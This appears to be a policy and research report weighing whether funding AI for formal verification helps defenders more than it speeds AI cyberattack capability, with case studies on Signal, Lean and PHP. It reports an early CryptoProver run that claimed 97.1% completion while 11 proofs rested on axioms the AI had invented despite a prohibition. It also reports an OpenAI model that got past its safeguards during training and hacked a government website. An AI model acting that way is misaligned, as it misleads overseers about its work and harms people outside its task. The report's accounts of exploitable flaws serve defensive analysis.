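TBPN Digest's *Axiom Math raises $200M to build mathematical superintelligence using formal verification* (2026) summarises an interview in which the startup's founder, Carina Hong, compares mathematics to coding, which improved AI more broadly than people expected when Anthropic began to focus on it. Harmonic, another startup, also describes its aim as mathematical superintelligence. Founders raising money have reason to exaggerate, and the summary notes that Axiom has yet to show that its skill in mathematics extends to verification in general.

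In an online discussion of the AI for Math Fund's announcement, one reader asked whether anybody should want to advance AI for mathematics, since it might speed up automated AI research. Another replied that programming ability matters more for that, and that guaranteed safe AI needs the mathematics. A sceptic suggested building the safety guarantees first and adding AI abilities as they arrived. The reply was that the guarantees required some advances in AI. That answer was reasonable in 2024, but by 2026 the laboratories had made many of those advances without the fund, and ARIA had adopted something close to the sceptic's plan.

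### Provers that got worse at other things

Training on proofs does not seem to make models better reasoners, since in one comparison a specialised prover did worse than the general model it was built from. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a seven-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, which writes Lean, against that general model on ordinary mathematics problems. Both answered in ordinary language. The prover scored 78.7% on the standard MATH problem set, against 83.6% for the general model. On a harder school competition it scored 11.0% against 16.7%, and it stayed behind even with 16 attempts at each problem.

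Liang and colleagues blame a reward that depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof. On one olympiad problem, for example, DeepSeek's prover substituted dozens of values into an equation and passed the results to automatic tactics, without using the equation's structure. The explanation is plausible, but the scores come from one pair of models, and Liang and colleagues didn't test a different reward.

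*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a general model that its developers had trained further on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. That training cut the model's score on a test of calling software tools, such as databases and weather services, from 89.4% to 4.6%. Chung and colleagues then trained the prover on 100 examples of searching Mathlib, and its score rose to 83.8%, although none of the examples involved the tools in the test. An AI that attacks computers has to use tools, so proof training alone would make it a worse attacker, but a laboratory could evidently reverse most of this loss with a small amount of further training.

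Other results suggest that writing formal proofs is a fairly separate skill from informal mathematical reasoning. For *FATE* (2025), a set of hard algebra problems, mathematicians marked the informal arguments that provers wrote before attempting the Lean code. On one part of the set, 48% of Goedel-Prover-V2's arguments were correct at the first attempt, but it produced a valid Lean proof for only 2% of the problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Its main weakness was writing Lean, and getting better at that need not improve its mathematics. Conversely, *MA-LoT* (2025) reports that training on informal reasoning alone barely improved a model's Lean proofs.

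Even within formal proof, skill at one kind of problem doesn't always carry over to another. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) report in *OptProver* that simple attempts to adapt a prover from olympiad problems to the mathematics of optimisation were ineffective, and that they needed a special training method. Bursuc and colleagues (2025) found that language models could write verified programs for 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier, but only 26.8% in Lean. They think the main reason is that the models had learned Lean from mathematics and had seen little verified code. If so, skill at proving theorems did not carry over well to verifying programs in the same language, and exploiting programs is even further from proving theorems.

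### Where the skill did carry over

Formal checkers can also help train models that never write a formal proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 ordinary-language proofs, then trained AI reviewers on the labels. These reviewers beat others trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks and, once trained, don't need Lean. A laboratory could use such a reviewer to train better general reasoning, so a free proof checker could contribute directly to the spillover that worries the sceptics. It is unclear how much Lean's labels helped, because the two groups of reviewers also trained on different proofs.

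In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles. Suppose a puzzle states that all managers have access to a building and that Alex isn't a manager. A model might conclude that Alex has no access, which doesn't follow, since engineers may have access too. Under their method, the model must state which facts each step uses. A solver then looks for a case where those facts are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, later steps may build on the conclusion. A step that doesn't follow earns a reward of 0.1, and a fully valid one earns 1. Four models became more accurate on three sets of puzzles, two of which they had not trained on. But the puzzles' premises were already written in formal logic, so the result is weak evidence about everyday reasoning.

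The most relevant experiment for code is in Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). A verifier normally only accepts or rejects a program, so a model learns nothing from it if every attempt fails. They rewarded the model for the share of small claims it proved, and penalised it for changing the specification or assuming what it had to prove. Its success rate at writing verified Dafny programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Its success rate on Rust programs also rose, from 17.2% to 36.6%, although it had never trained on Rust or its verifier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) reports similar gains on sets of verified-code problems outside the model's training data.

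Ma and colleagues then had their model repair real faults in Python projects as well as write proofs. Starting from a version already trained to verify code, the model raised the share of faults it fixed from 59.6% to 72.5%. This apparent gain in ordinary programming might come entirely from the reward they also gave for repairs that passed tests. In a second run, without a separate model to help complete proofs, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8% with no clear trend. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 109 faults, in which case the two runs' best results would differ by four repairs. Both runs included proof-writing, so neither shows how the model would have done without it.

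A model may carry over the habit of learning from mistakes from one kind of task to another. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained a model on informal mathematics with feedback from a teacher. The training did not improve the model's coding when it had only one attempt, but did when it received several rounds of feedback. Proof training and exploit development also consist largely of reading error messages and trying again.

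The evidence is thin, since most of these experiments used models with 35 billion parameters or fewer and none of the results concern cyberattacks. The results suggest that heavy training on proofs alone narrows what a model can do, while mixing proof-checking with other training, as frontier laboratories do, can help it somewhat.

### A small addition to a large supply

The most common reply to this worry is that laboratories already have more checkable tasks than any funder could give them. Lean is free, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, gives the model 1 point for a proof that Lean accepts and −1 otherwise. Programs can also generate tasks, and *SynLogic* (2025) describes logic puzzles that a computer creates and marks in large numbers.

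The sums of money support this reply. Suppose the funders' $385m a year all went straight into general AI research, on top of the $12bn that Anthropic alone spent last year. If progress again grows with the square root of spending, a dangerous capability 24 months away would arrive earlier by

24 × [1 − (12,000 / 12,385)^0.5] ≈ 0.4 months,

or about 11 days. In reality only part of the money helps general research, and the other laboratories spend billions too.

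But tasks differ greatly in value. Seed-Prover's developers discarded any problem the model had already proved more than three times, along with any it couldn't prove at all before this stage of training. Useful tasks have to be hard but possible, and a model runs out of them as it improves. In SynLogic's tests, adding logic puzzles to a mixture of mathematics and coding tasks raised all five reported scores by one to ten points with the same number of training steps, even though the models already had plenty of tasks.

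If laboratories need new challenges as much as Dalrymple thinks, ARIA's worked examples, such as a verified firewall, could do good or harm out of proportion to their cost. If laboratories already have enough tasks, the examples will do little of either. Most likely, a handful of firewall tasks would hardly change a model's general reasoning but could teach it a lot about how firewalls fail.

### Why defenders need proofs more than attackers do

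Tools for writing and checking proofs should help defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one input that breaks a program, and can confirm that it works by running it, without a proof assistant. A defender who wants to show that no input breaks the program needs a proof, a checker and often a library.

Tools for proving programs safe also find bugs. Suppose a program copies two pieces of data into a space of 200 bytes, after checking that their lengths add up to at most 200. If it adds the lengths as 8-bit numbers, which wrap around after 255, then lengths of 200 and 100 give a total of 44 instead of 300. The check passes, and the program writes 100 bytes past the end of the space. An engineer who tries to prove this program safe with a tactic like Lean's bv_decide will get values that make it fail, such as 200 and 100, instead of a proof. Those values help the engineer fix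 the program, but they could also help an attacker start writing an exploit.

Most failed proofs are less informative. Ma and colleagues took correct programs, removed the hints that verifiers rely on, and asked models to restore the hints. Before training, their 35-billion-parameter model completed the proofs for only 67.4% of the programs. Because all the programs were correct, none of the failures indicated a flaw in the code.

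The better a prover is, the more likely its failures are to point to real flaws. Suppose that 5% of a system's components contain a flaw and that the prover never proves a flawed one. If it proves 67.4% of the sound components, only about 14% of its failures point to real flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 proved 95.4% of the programs in the same test, and at that rate about 53% of failures would point to real flaws. A nearly perfect prover would therefore give attackers and defenders the same short list of places to look, so it matters who runs it first. A company can check its software before release, but millions of devices already run code that anyone can examine. Theorem's project with Anthropic found bugs that had been in public libraries for years.

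ARIA's toolkit is meant to store counterexamples from failed proofs. ARIA could reduce this risk by keeping counterexamples for software already in use private until the maintainers have fixed the flaws.

### How long a proof protects

Defenders also point out that a flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody patches it, while a proof lasts. Suppose attackers find a new flaw in a program every month and each flaw takes two months to patch. The program is then always exposed. If a proof rules out nine in ten of these flaws, attackers find one every ten months and the program is exposed about a fifth of the time.

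This argument holds once people have installed the verified program. Until then the attacker has the advantage, because a new attack works immediately against software already running and may do its damage before the patch. Owners who never install patches won't install a verified replacement either, so their old flaws will remain. A proof also covers only one version of the code, so the guarantee ends if the next update comes without a new proof.

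### Which spending is most selective

Spending is selective if it speeds progress in verification much more than progress in attack. No experiment has measured this for the main kinds of spending, so the ranking below, from most to least selective, is a judgement.

| Spending | Help for verification | Help for attack |
|---|---|---|
| A verified network component | Protects everyone who installs it | Little, apart from published proofs that others can train on |
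| A specification tool | Supplies something laboratories lack | Could turn ordinary software into training tasks |
| A mathematics library | Mostly indirect for software | Indirect, through training in reasoning |
| A general prover | Large, but laboratories are building it anyway | Better training methods, and failures that point to flaws |

The specification tool is the hardest to rank. If it made specifications easy to write for payroll or hospital software, it would help verify that software, but it would also let laboratories train models to write many kinds of ordinary code. It ranks above the library because verification needs it much more, though its side effect on capabilities could be the second largest in the table, after the general prover's.

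A funder should consider the size of the net gain as well as selectivity. For example, a verified component might bring usable verification forward by half a month with no side effect, while a specification tool might bring it forward by six months but also bring attack capabilities forward by one. The tool is less selective, but its net gain is five months, compared with half a month for the component.

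### A measurement that would settle it

A laboratory could train three copies of the same model with the same amount of computing. The first would train on the usual mixture of tasks, the second would have a fifth of that mixture replaced with proofs, and the third would have the same fifth replaced with some other new kind of checkable task. The third copy is necessary because any new kind of task might help, as SynLogic's puzzles did. The laboratory would then test each copy on verification, informal mathematics, ordinary coding, and finding and exploiting flaws in isolated practice systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, lists what such comparisons have to account for: training data, prompts, tools, the computing used to answer, and any earlier exposure to the test.

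Dividing each difference in scores by the normal monthly gain converts it into months of progress. Suppose the proof-trained copy scores 12 points higher than the third copy on verification and one point higher on attack. If new models normally gain three points a month on verification and two on attack, proof training has brought verification forward by four months and attack by half a month. The laboratory would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, because small models may not behave like large ones.

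Tools that people use directly need a different test. ARIA's Red Team will attack verified components every eight weeks until late 2027. In some of those rounds, ARIA could also have the team attack unverified programs, using ARIA's proof toolkit on only half of them. If the toolkit helped the team break in much faster, ARIA would know before releasing it to everyone else.

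## Whether finding proofs is still the obstacle

Harmonic and Axiom Math have received about 70% of the $800m that funders have announced for AI-assisted verification. Both companies began by building provers for mathematics, so most of the money has gone to teams that specialise in finding proofs. AI can now find proofs cheaply for some kinds of code. If something else is holding verification back, better provers won't bring usable verification much sooner.

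### What AI proved about Signal

The best-known example of verification taking less work comes from *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, in which Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) verified curve25519-dalek, a library that does some of the arithmetic in Signal's encryption. Inc. Russia reported that Signal's protocol had been verified in half a day and compared this with five months' work by three specialists. However, the researchers did not verify the protocol, which is the set of rules that phones follow to agree on keys and exchange messages.

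Much of this arithmetic uses remainders. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves 2. The library's modulus, P, has 77 digits, so the program has to store each number in several pieces and carry between them. Testing could easily miss a mistake in a rare carry. In simplified form, the requirement for addition is

value(add(a, b)) = (value(a) + value(b)) mod P.

People wrote the requirements for the library's public functions, supplied definitions, arithmetic facts and 48 axioms, and chose the order in which the AI should work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in a system called CryptoProver, then wrote the intermediate claims and all the proofs in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, checked the result. CryptoProver kept the public requirements fixed, so the AI couldn't make its task easier by weakening them.

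The proof shows that the library's functions return the results the requirements specify. It doesn't show that the encryption is secure, or that an attacker can't learn a key by timing the calculations. Sun and colleagues also warn against comparing the two durations directly. The specialists' five months is calendar time, while the 11.4 hours excludes the time people spent preparing everything the AI needed.

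An early version of CryptoProver reported finishing 97.1% of the library, but an audit found 11 proofs that relied on axioms the AI had invented. One axiom stated that any bytes are the correct compressed form of any point on the curve, so a compression function could return random bytes and still pass. The prompt prohibited adding axioms, but no automatic check enforced this. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45, so it was already able to find the proofs.

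Google DeepMind announced a proof about the protocol itself in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that DeepMind's system took four weeks to prove certain security properties of Signal's core cryptographic code, such as protecting messages sent before and after someone briefly compromises a phone. Researchers wrote the specifications with help from AI models, and human experts reviewed every one. As a test, they put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved both buggy versions insecure.

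The proof covers the compiled program for Arm processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the program's instructions match a mathematical model of the processor. But UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that the work covers only parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation sped it up. Google paid for the project and hasn't disclosed the cost. This is further evidence that frontier laboratories will develop AI that can write proofs about software even without grants.

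### Writing proofs and working out what to prove

In benchmarks from late 2025, proofs about real software were still expensive. One task in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of proofs about Rust systems, cost more than $500 with Claude Opus 4.5, which still failed to prove the main property. Eight months later, Fable 5 verified a whole library for less.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost of verifying cryptographic code from scratch at a few dollars per line. It also compares three models on seven hard proofs that would probably each take a person hours. Only Claude Opus 5 completed each of the seven in a single session, and it cost 2.5 times less than Opus 4.8.

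At $3 a line, verifying a program as long as the seL4 microkernel would cost about $28,000, whereas proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years. A kernel is probably harder to verify than a cipher, but even ten times $28,000 would be much less than 11 years of an expert's salary.

Some proofs still need human ideas. Lean FRO (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey, a co-founder of &Truth, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker stops different parts of a program from using the same data in conflicting ways. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to devise the new proof strategies. With AI, the job took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, which is only about four or five times faster. However, Sergey used Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer the best models.

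Working out what to prove is harder for models than finding the proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in software such as the database SQLite, each of which broke a rule the code was meant to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found all 21 when researchers gave it the rule and had it reason through an informal proof that the code was correct, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. No kernel checked these proofs, but the difference shows how much harder the job is without a specification.

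Models are getting better at this too. When they reviewed code without being given the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models remembered many of the older bugs, which may account for some of the improvement. Of the nine bugs that no model remembered, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

A grant for AI that infers specifications could therefore become redundant, as a grant for a prover can. The risk is greatest for software like SQLite, because a model can learn from public documentation what a database should do, but not a hospital's unwritten rules.

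### Specifications that look right

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research thinks the main bottleneck is checking that specifications are right. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines its title phrase as turning what a user informally wants into requirements that a computer can check. This is hard because only the user can settle what they want. For example, removing duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could give 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Either reading can be made precise, and a program can be proved to meet the wrong one.

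Lahiri proposes testing a specification before anyone writes the program. The tester takes a correct answer, alters it in various ways, and counts how many of the wrong answers the specification rejects. One of his examples is a specification by GPT-4 for finding the items that two lists share. It required every item in the answer to be in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. Here is how it handles five wrong answers:

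| Wrong answer | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification rejects only two of the five because it doesn't require the answer to include *all* the shared items. The corrected version adds that requirement. Expert reviewers had rated the original "strong", but an automated test found the omission.

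This method needs some known correct answers, and wrong ones that resemble real mistakes by people and AI. Another system, TiCoder, finds inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that the developers judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems. Lahiri lists larger systems with side effects and concurrency as an open challenge.

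June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft warn that AI-written specifications can create a false sense of security. The specification that fooled the reviewers supports their warning. It was two lines long, while a real system may need thousands. A company that takes "verified" to mean "safe" may also test less, and could end up with more undetected bugs than if it had no proof.

Reusing definitions can reduce how much people have to review. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) proposes an AI system for designing and verifying protocols that let computers agree on shared data. People would check the common definitions once, then review only the parts specific to each new protocol. Someone would still have to confirm that each formal version matches the intended protocol.

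### How Lean accepted a false proof

Even with a correct specification, a proof is worth little if the checker accepts false ones. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. It contained no "sorry" but exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

According to extracts from the developers' account, posted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" on 28 July. False is Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any theorem. Gopinathan reported the bug, and the developers posted a fix an hour later.

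The bug involved types, the categories into which Lean sorts everything. A type can have parameters, such as the kind of item a list contains. A parameter that a definition names but never uses is called a phantom. When one type is nested inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to help check the definition. The auxiliary type omitted phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for them and could accept an invalid entry. Lean's ordinary front end rejects such entries, so exploiting the bug required sending the definition directly to the kernel. The error was in the kernel's code, not in the logic Lean is based on.

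Rechecking a proof with a separately written kernel should catch this kind of mistake, but Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative checker, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had recently fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these types was ported from the official code. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a proof that parts of that checker are correct, but partial verification doesn't rule out bugs in the rest.

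If a false proof had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past each kernel, it would get past two kernels once in a million attempts only if the chances were independent. The real chance is higher, because kernels can share code and mistakes, and someone using AI can search for a proof that gets past both. A later bug let one false proof through both Lean's kernel and nanoda, although Lean FRO believes lean4lean does not have that bug.

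AI also helps to find these bugs before anyone misuses them. In the week before Gopinathan's report, Patrick Hulin found a different kernel bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lean FRO acknowledged when it released the fix. Lean FRO's current plan includes a single command that rechecks a proof with every kernel shipped with Lean, more internal checks, and support for new kernels. Kernel bugs look like the easiest obstacle to reduce with modest sums, because a kernel is small and everyone benefits from each repair.

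### What a proof leaves out

Will Wilson of Antithesis, the testing company that found flaws in its own verified code, objects that a proof can't protect software from hardware failures or users' mistakes. The company describes its competing product as a detailed simulation that deliberately introduces common faults, and says it raised $105m in its latest funding round (Antithesis, 2026).

Independent evidence supports part of his objection. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, reports a buffer overflow found by running a verified version of the compression program zlib on many generated inputs. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed to be correct. The article also reports a way to make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. Neither bug contradicted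 anything the proof had established.

Losses can be very large even when code does what its designers intended. In April 2026, an attacker took $292m from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO in one transaction. According to Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software, the contract that released the money did what it was designed to do. Proving that it followed its design would not have prevented the theft.

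But these examples don't show that testing can replace proof. A simulation finds only the failures that its faults and inputs trigger, so it can't establish that no others exist. Proofs can also be extended to cover more of the system. DeepMind's proof of Signal's code includes the behaviour of the processor, and Theorem's project with Anthropic proved properties of compiled code. Each extension replaces an assumption with a mathematical model that may be wrong, so there is still something to test. DARPA's HACMS programme used both proof and testing.

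### When the code changes

Suppose an online shop has proved that its checkout always charges the sum of the prices in the basket. A programmer then makes the calculation faster. The requirement is the same, but the old proof may refer to steps that no longer exist, in which case somebody has to repair or replace it.

Next, the shop introduces discounts. The old requirement is now false, so no prover can prove it. Somebody has to decide how discounts combine and whether a total can fall below zero, and then check every other proof that relied on the old requirement. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that many, if not most, changes to software alter its specification in this way. The paper presents this as folk wisdom among experts and gives no data.

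AI is already making simpler repairs much cheaper. In Theorem's project with Anthropic, Claude fixed bugs it had found and wrote new proofs for the corrected software, according to РБК-Украина. A typical proof in that project is about 600,000 lines long, far more than a person would want to repair by hand. If curve25519-dalek changed every month and its requirements stayed the same, redoing the entire proof each time would cost about $5,600 a year, based on CryptoProver's recorded cost.

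That estimate leaves out the people who prepare the AI's task and update the requirements. Sun and colleagues call how to maintain AI-written proofs a pressing open question. Their AI's proofs had about half as many lines as the human version, but were organised so differently that an engineer who knew the original would have to learn a new structure. This matters less if AI writes a new proof instead of someone editing the old one by hand, though the engineer still has to understand the requirements.

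### Which obstacles the money addresses

| Obstacle | Main funded effort | Share of that effort's money |
|---|---|---|
| Finding proofs | Harmonic and Axiom Math | Probably most of their $559m |
| Getting specifications right | ARIA's toolkit | Part of up to £32.2m, or 55% of the programme |
| Trusting the checker | Lean FRO | No published figure; one of eight areas in its plan |
| Gaps between the model and the world | ARIA's Red Team | £2m to £3m planned, or 3–5% of the programme |
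| Keeping proofs up to date | ARIA's proof database | Part of the same £32.2m |

ARIA's £32.2m is the original £14.2m for software and interfaces plus the £18m it later moved to tooling. It covers many things besides judging specifications and updating proofs, so the share for each of those could be small. For trust in the checker, the publicly known gifts to Lean FRO total about $7.3m, less than 1% of the $800m. Amazon's undisclosed donation would raise that total, but most of Lean FRO's work is on other things.

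DARPA's mathematics programme does not directly address any of these obstacles for software, because its evaluations exclude software verification. DARPA did help pay for CryptoProver, but under a separate contract. The fund's first AI for Math awards, totalling $18m, went almost entirely to mathematics.

The imbalance may be sound for investors, because a company can charge for a prover more easily than for a kernel bug fix that everyone gets free. For public and philanthropic funders, though, the table is a reason to put the next grant into specifications and independent checking instead of another prover.

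### How much risk faster proofs could remove

The sceptics' strongest conclusion is that faster proofs would leave most of the risk in place. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that people must assume that any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws. It supports each step of this argument with attacks on systems that came with credible assurances.

ARIA's own estimate that "pure cyber" causes 30–40% of the damage from cyberattacks helps to put a number on this. Suppose the true figure is 35%, that proofs rule out nine in ten of the flaws involved, and that a fifth of software has been verified and installed. The share of damage prevented is

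0.35 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 6%.

Making the prover ten times faster would not by itself change any of these three numbers. Even if every program were verified, the result would be only about 32%.

Supporters of verification accept much of this. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes proof as one layer of defence among several. If the proof is sound, an attacker cannot exploit a mismatch between the program and its specification, and must look for side channels or false assumptions about the world in the specification. People can then concentrate their testing on those weaknesses.

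The funders also reply that cheap proofs could greatly increase the share of software that is verified. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that verification can spread widely once AI automates its hardest and slowest part. Galois sells verification work and so has an interest in this claim, but labour has clearly been a large part of the cost. If verified software rose from a fifth to four-fifths of what people use, the share of damage prevented in the example would rise from 6% to 25%.

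The two sides therefore differ mainly on what keeps that share low. If the reason is that proofs are too expensive, better provers will raise the share. If companies don't know what to specify, or lose nothing when their software fails, even a free prover would barely change it. ARIA's cybersecurity projects could help show which is true if each team recorded the hours it spent on specifications, proofs and deployment.

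## Which capabilities have arrived first so far

AI was first able to prove very hard theorems. A few months later it could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, and a few months after that it could verify a software library that people use. Most of the software that attackers target still has no formal proof.

| Date | Attack | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | | Signal starts using a new encryption component whose design and code experts have formally analysed |
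| December 2025 | | AxiomProver proves all 12 problems of the Putnam exam |
| April 2026 | A model completes the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack | |
| July 2026 | Researchers use AI to find a WordPress flaw, which attackers then exploit | |
| August 2026 | | Claude Fable 5 writes the proofs for a cryptographic library |
| September 2026 | OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level | |
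| October 2026 | Governments and companies take websites offline because of AI-found flaws in PHP | Claude turns the tests of 123 libraries into specifications and proves them |
| November 2026 | | Google DeepMind announces its proof about Signal's core code |

### What AI can now attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests powerful models. In April 2026, a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a computer network for the first time. A real network may be harder to attack, because its owners can notice an intruder and respond. In the same month, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws and write exploits for them by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

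OpenAI was assessing its own product when it labelled Astra Critical on 1 September. An incident that came to light the same month is more direct evidence. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, apparently without being told to.

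The WordPress flaw shows how cheap an attack has become. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found it in about ten hours for about $25. The flaw let anyone take over a website without a password, and was the first of its kind in WordPress's core code in almost a decade. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* reports that attackers used it to install programs that let them back in later.

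PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including those that use WordPress. On 21 October its developers released a fix for two flaws that could let attackers take control of a server without a password. According to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), the security firm Calif had found them in August, using GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz found them independently some weeks later. Details leaked the day before the fix, and many organisations shut their sites rather than risk an attack. The Netherlands took its national digital identity service offline, and Britain took down 32 government services.

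It is less clear how many servers attackers broke into. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Amazon said attackers were exploiting the flaw widely, while the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack. Calif's researchers contributed their own expertise, so the PHP case is evidence of what skilled people can do with AI. The simulated network attack and the Australian incident are better evidence that AI can attack by itself.

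### Three thresholds for verification

A sensible threshold for finding proofs is that AI can prove a widely used software library correct once people have written the requirements. The earliest clear case is Sun and colleagues' work on curve25519-dalek, published in August 2026, four months after the simulated network attack. If the threshold were a mathematics exam, AI would have reached it four months before the attack, with AxiomProver's perfect Putnam score, which The Indian Express dates to December 2025. The August date is more relevant because attackers break into software.

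One possible threshold for writing specifications is that AI can write them for a large number of real programs. Anthropic announced that AI could do this on 22 October 2026, the day after the PHP fix, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). But the specifications only rule out crashes, for inputs of up to 64 megabytes, so Claude didn't have to work out what each library was for.

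A stricter threshold would require AI to specify what a complicated system should do without experts checking each requirement. Nobody has publicly met it. Experts reviewed every specification for the Signal proof, and Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". This was partly by choice. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, Swarat Chaudhuri of Google DeepMind doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be setting its own exam. If other developers agree with him, the threshold could stay unmet long after models are able to meet it.

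Verified systems could count as in use once one widely used product includes a verified component. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes the formal analysis of a component that Signal, an app with an estimated 218 million downloads, deployed in October 2025, six months before the simulated attack. This threshold is low, and systems such as DARPA's helicopter arguably met something like it years earlier. If the threshold is instead that verified code makes up most of the software exposed to attackers, the PHP shutdown shows that it is still far from being met.

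Verification therefore arrived first if measured by mathematical proofs or a single verified component, and second if measured by proofs about a working library. If measured by protected infrastructure, it has not yet arrived. General models achieved near-perfect ProofBench scores in October, but their proving ability did not help the websites that went offline that month, because nobody had applied it to the software those websites ran.

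### How much software has a proof

There seems to be no public count of critical software with machine-checked proofs. The results published in 2026 at least show roughly what AI added:

- **Open-source libraries.** OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's proofs about the 123 libraries at around 180 million lines. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard, which is a much stronger result than showing that it won't crash.
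- **Cryptography.** *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports about 5,100 theorems, with 125,000 lines of proof. Sun and colleagues also verified a widely used implementation of the cipher ChaCha20, which nobody had verified before.
- **Compilers.** *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.
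- **Messaging.** DeepMind's proof covers Signal's core code but, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains, takes the low-level cryptography as an assumption.

Hardly anybody runs the RISC-V versions of the libraries that Claude verified. Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, which supplies the cryptography for Windows and Azure, may reach far more people. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company writes new cryptography in Rust and verifies it in Lean. According to a third-party summary of Microsoft Research's *Scaling cryptographic verification to boost computer security*, some of the verified code is already in production.

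Most of these programs are fairly small, and many have a published standard that specifies exactly what they should do. Other critical software is larger and less well defined. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Pour repérer des bugs dans des logiciels sensibles* gives more than 80,000 lines of code for a pacemaker, 170,000 for an infusion pump and more than seven million for an MRI scanner. At roughly $3 a line, as for cryptography, proofs for the three would cost about $240,000, $510,000 and $21m. A manufacturer could afford those sums, but they leave out the work of deciding what an MRI scanner's software must do, which could easily cost more than the proofs.

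### What the funders' money contributed

Money earmarked for AI verification contributed to some of the protective milestones. The last column is a judgement based mainly on how soon someone else did something similar.

| Milestone | Earmarked money | Likely delay without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's new component, October 2025 | None known | None |
| Putnam exam, December 2025 | Axiom's investors | Up to four months |
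| Cryptographic library, August 2026 | DARPA, in part | About a month |
| 123 libraries, October 2026 | None known, apart from any investment in Theorem | Little or none |
| Signal's core code, November 2026 | Lean's donors, indirectly | Perhaps some weeks |

The Putnam result is the clearest case of funding making a capability arrive sooner. General models caught up within about four months, so Axiom's investors can have brought the milestone forward by that much at most. Their money went directly into a prover, and the capability it advanced was mathematical.

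DARPA helped pay for the August result. Without its money, something comparable would probably still have appeared soon, because *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software* came out in September. More money could not have produced the result much earlier either, because Sun and colleagues used Claude Fable 5, which was released in June. Even if they had finished on the day of its release, they would have been two months later than the simulated attack. An older model might have worked with more human help, but no university grant could have made Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner.

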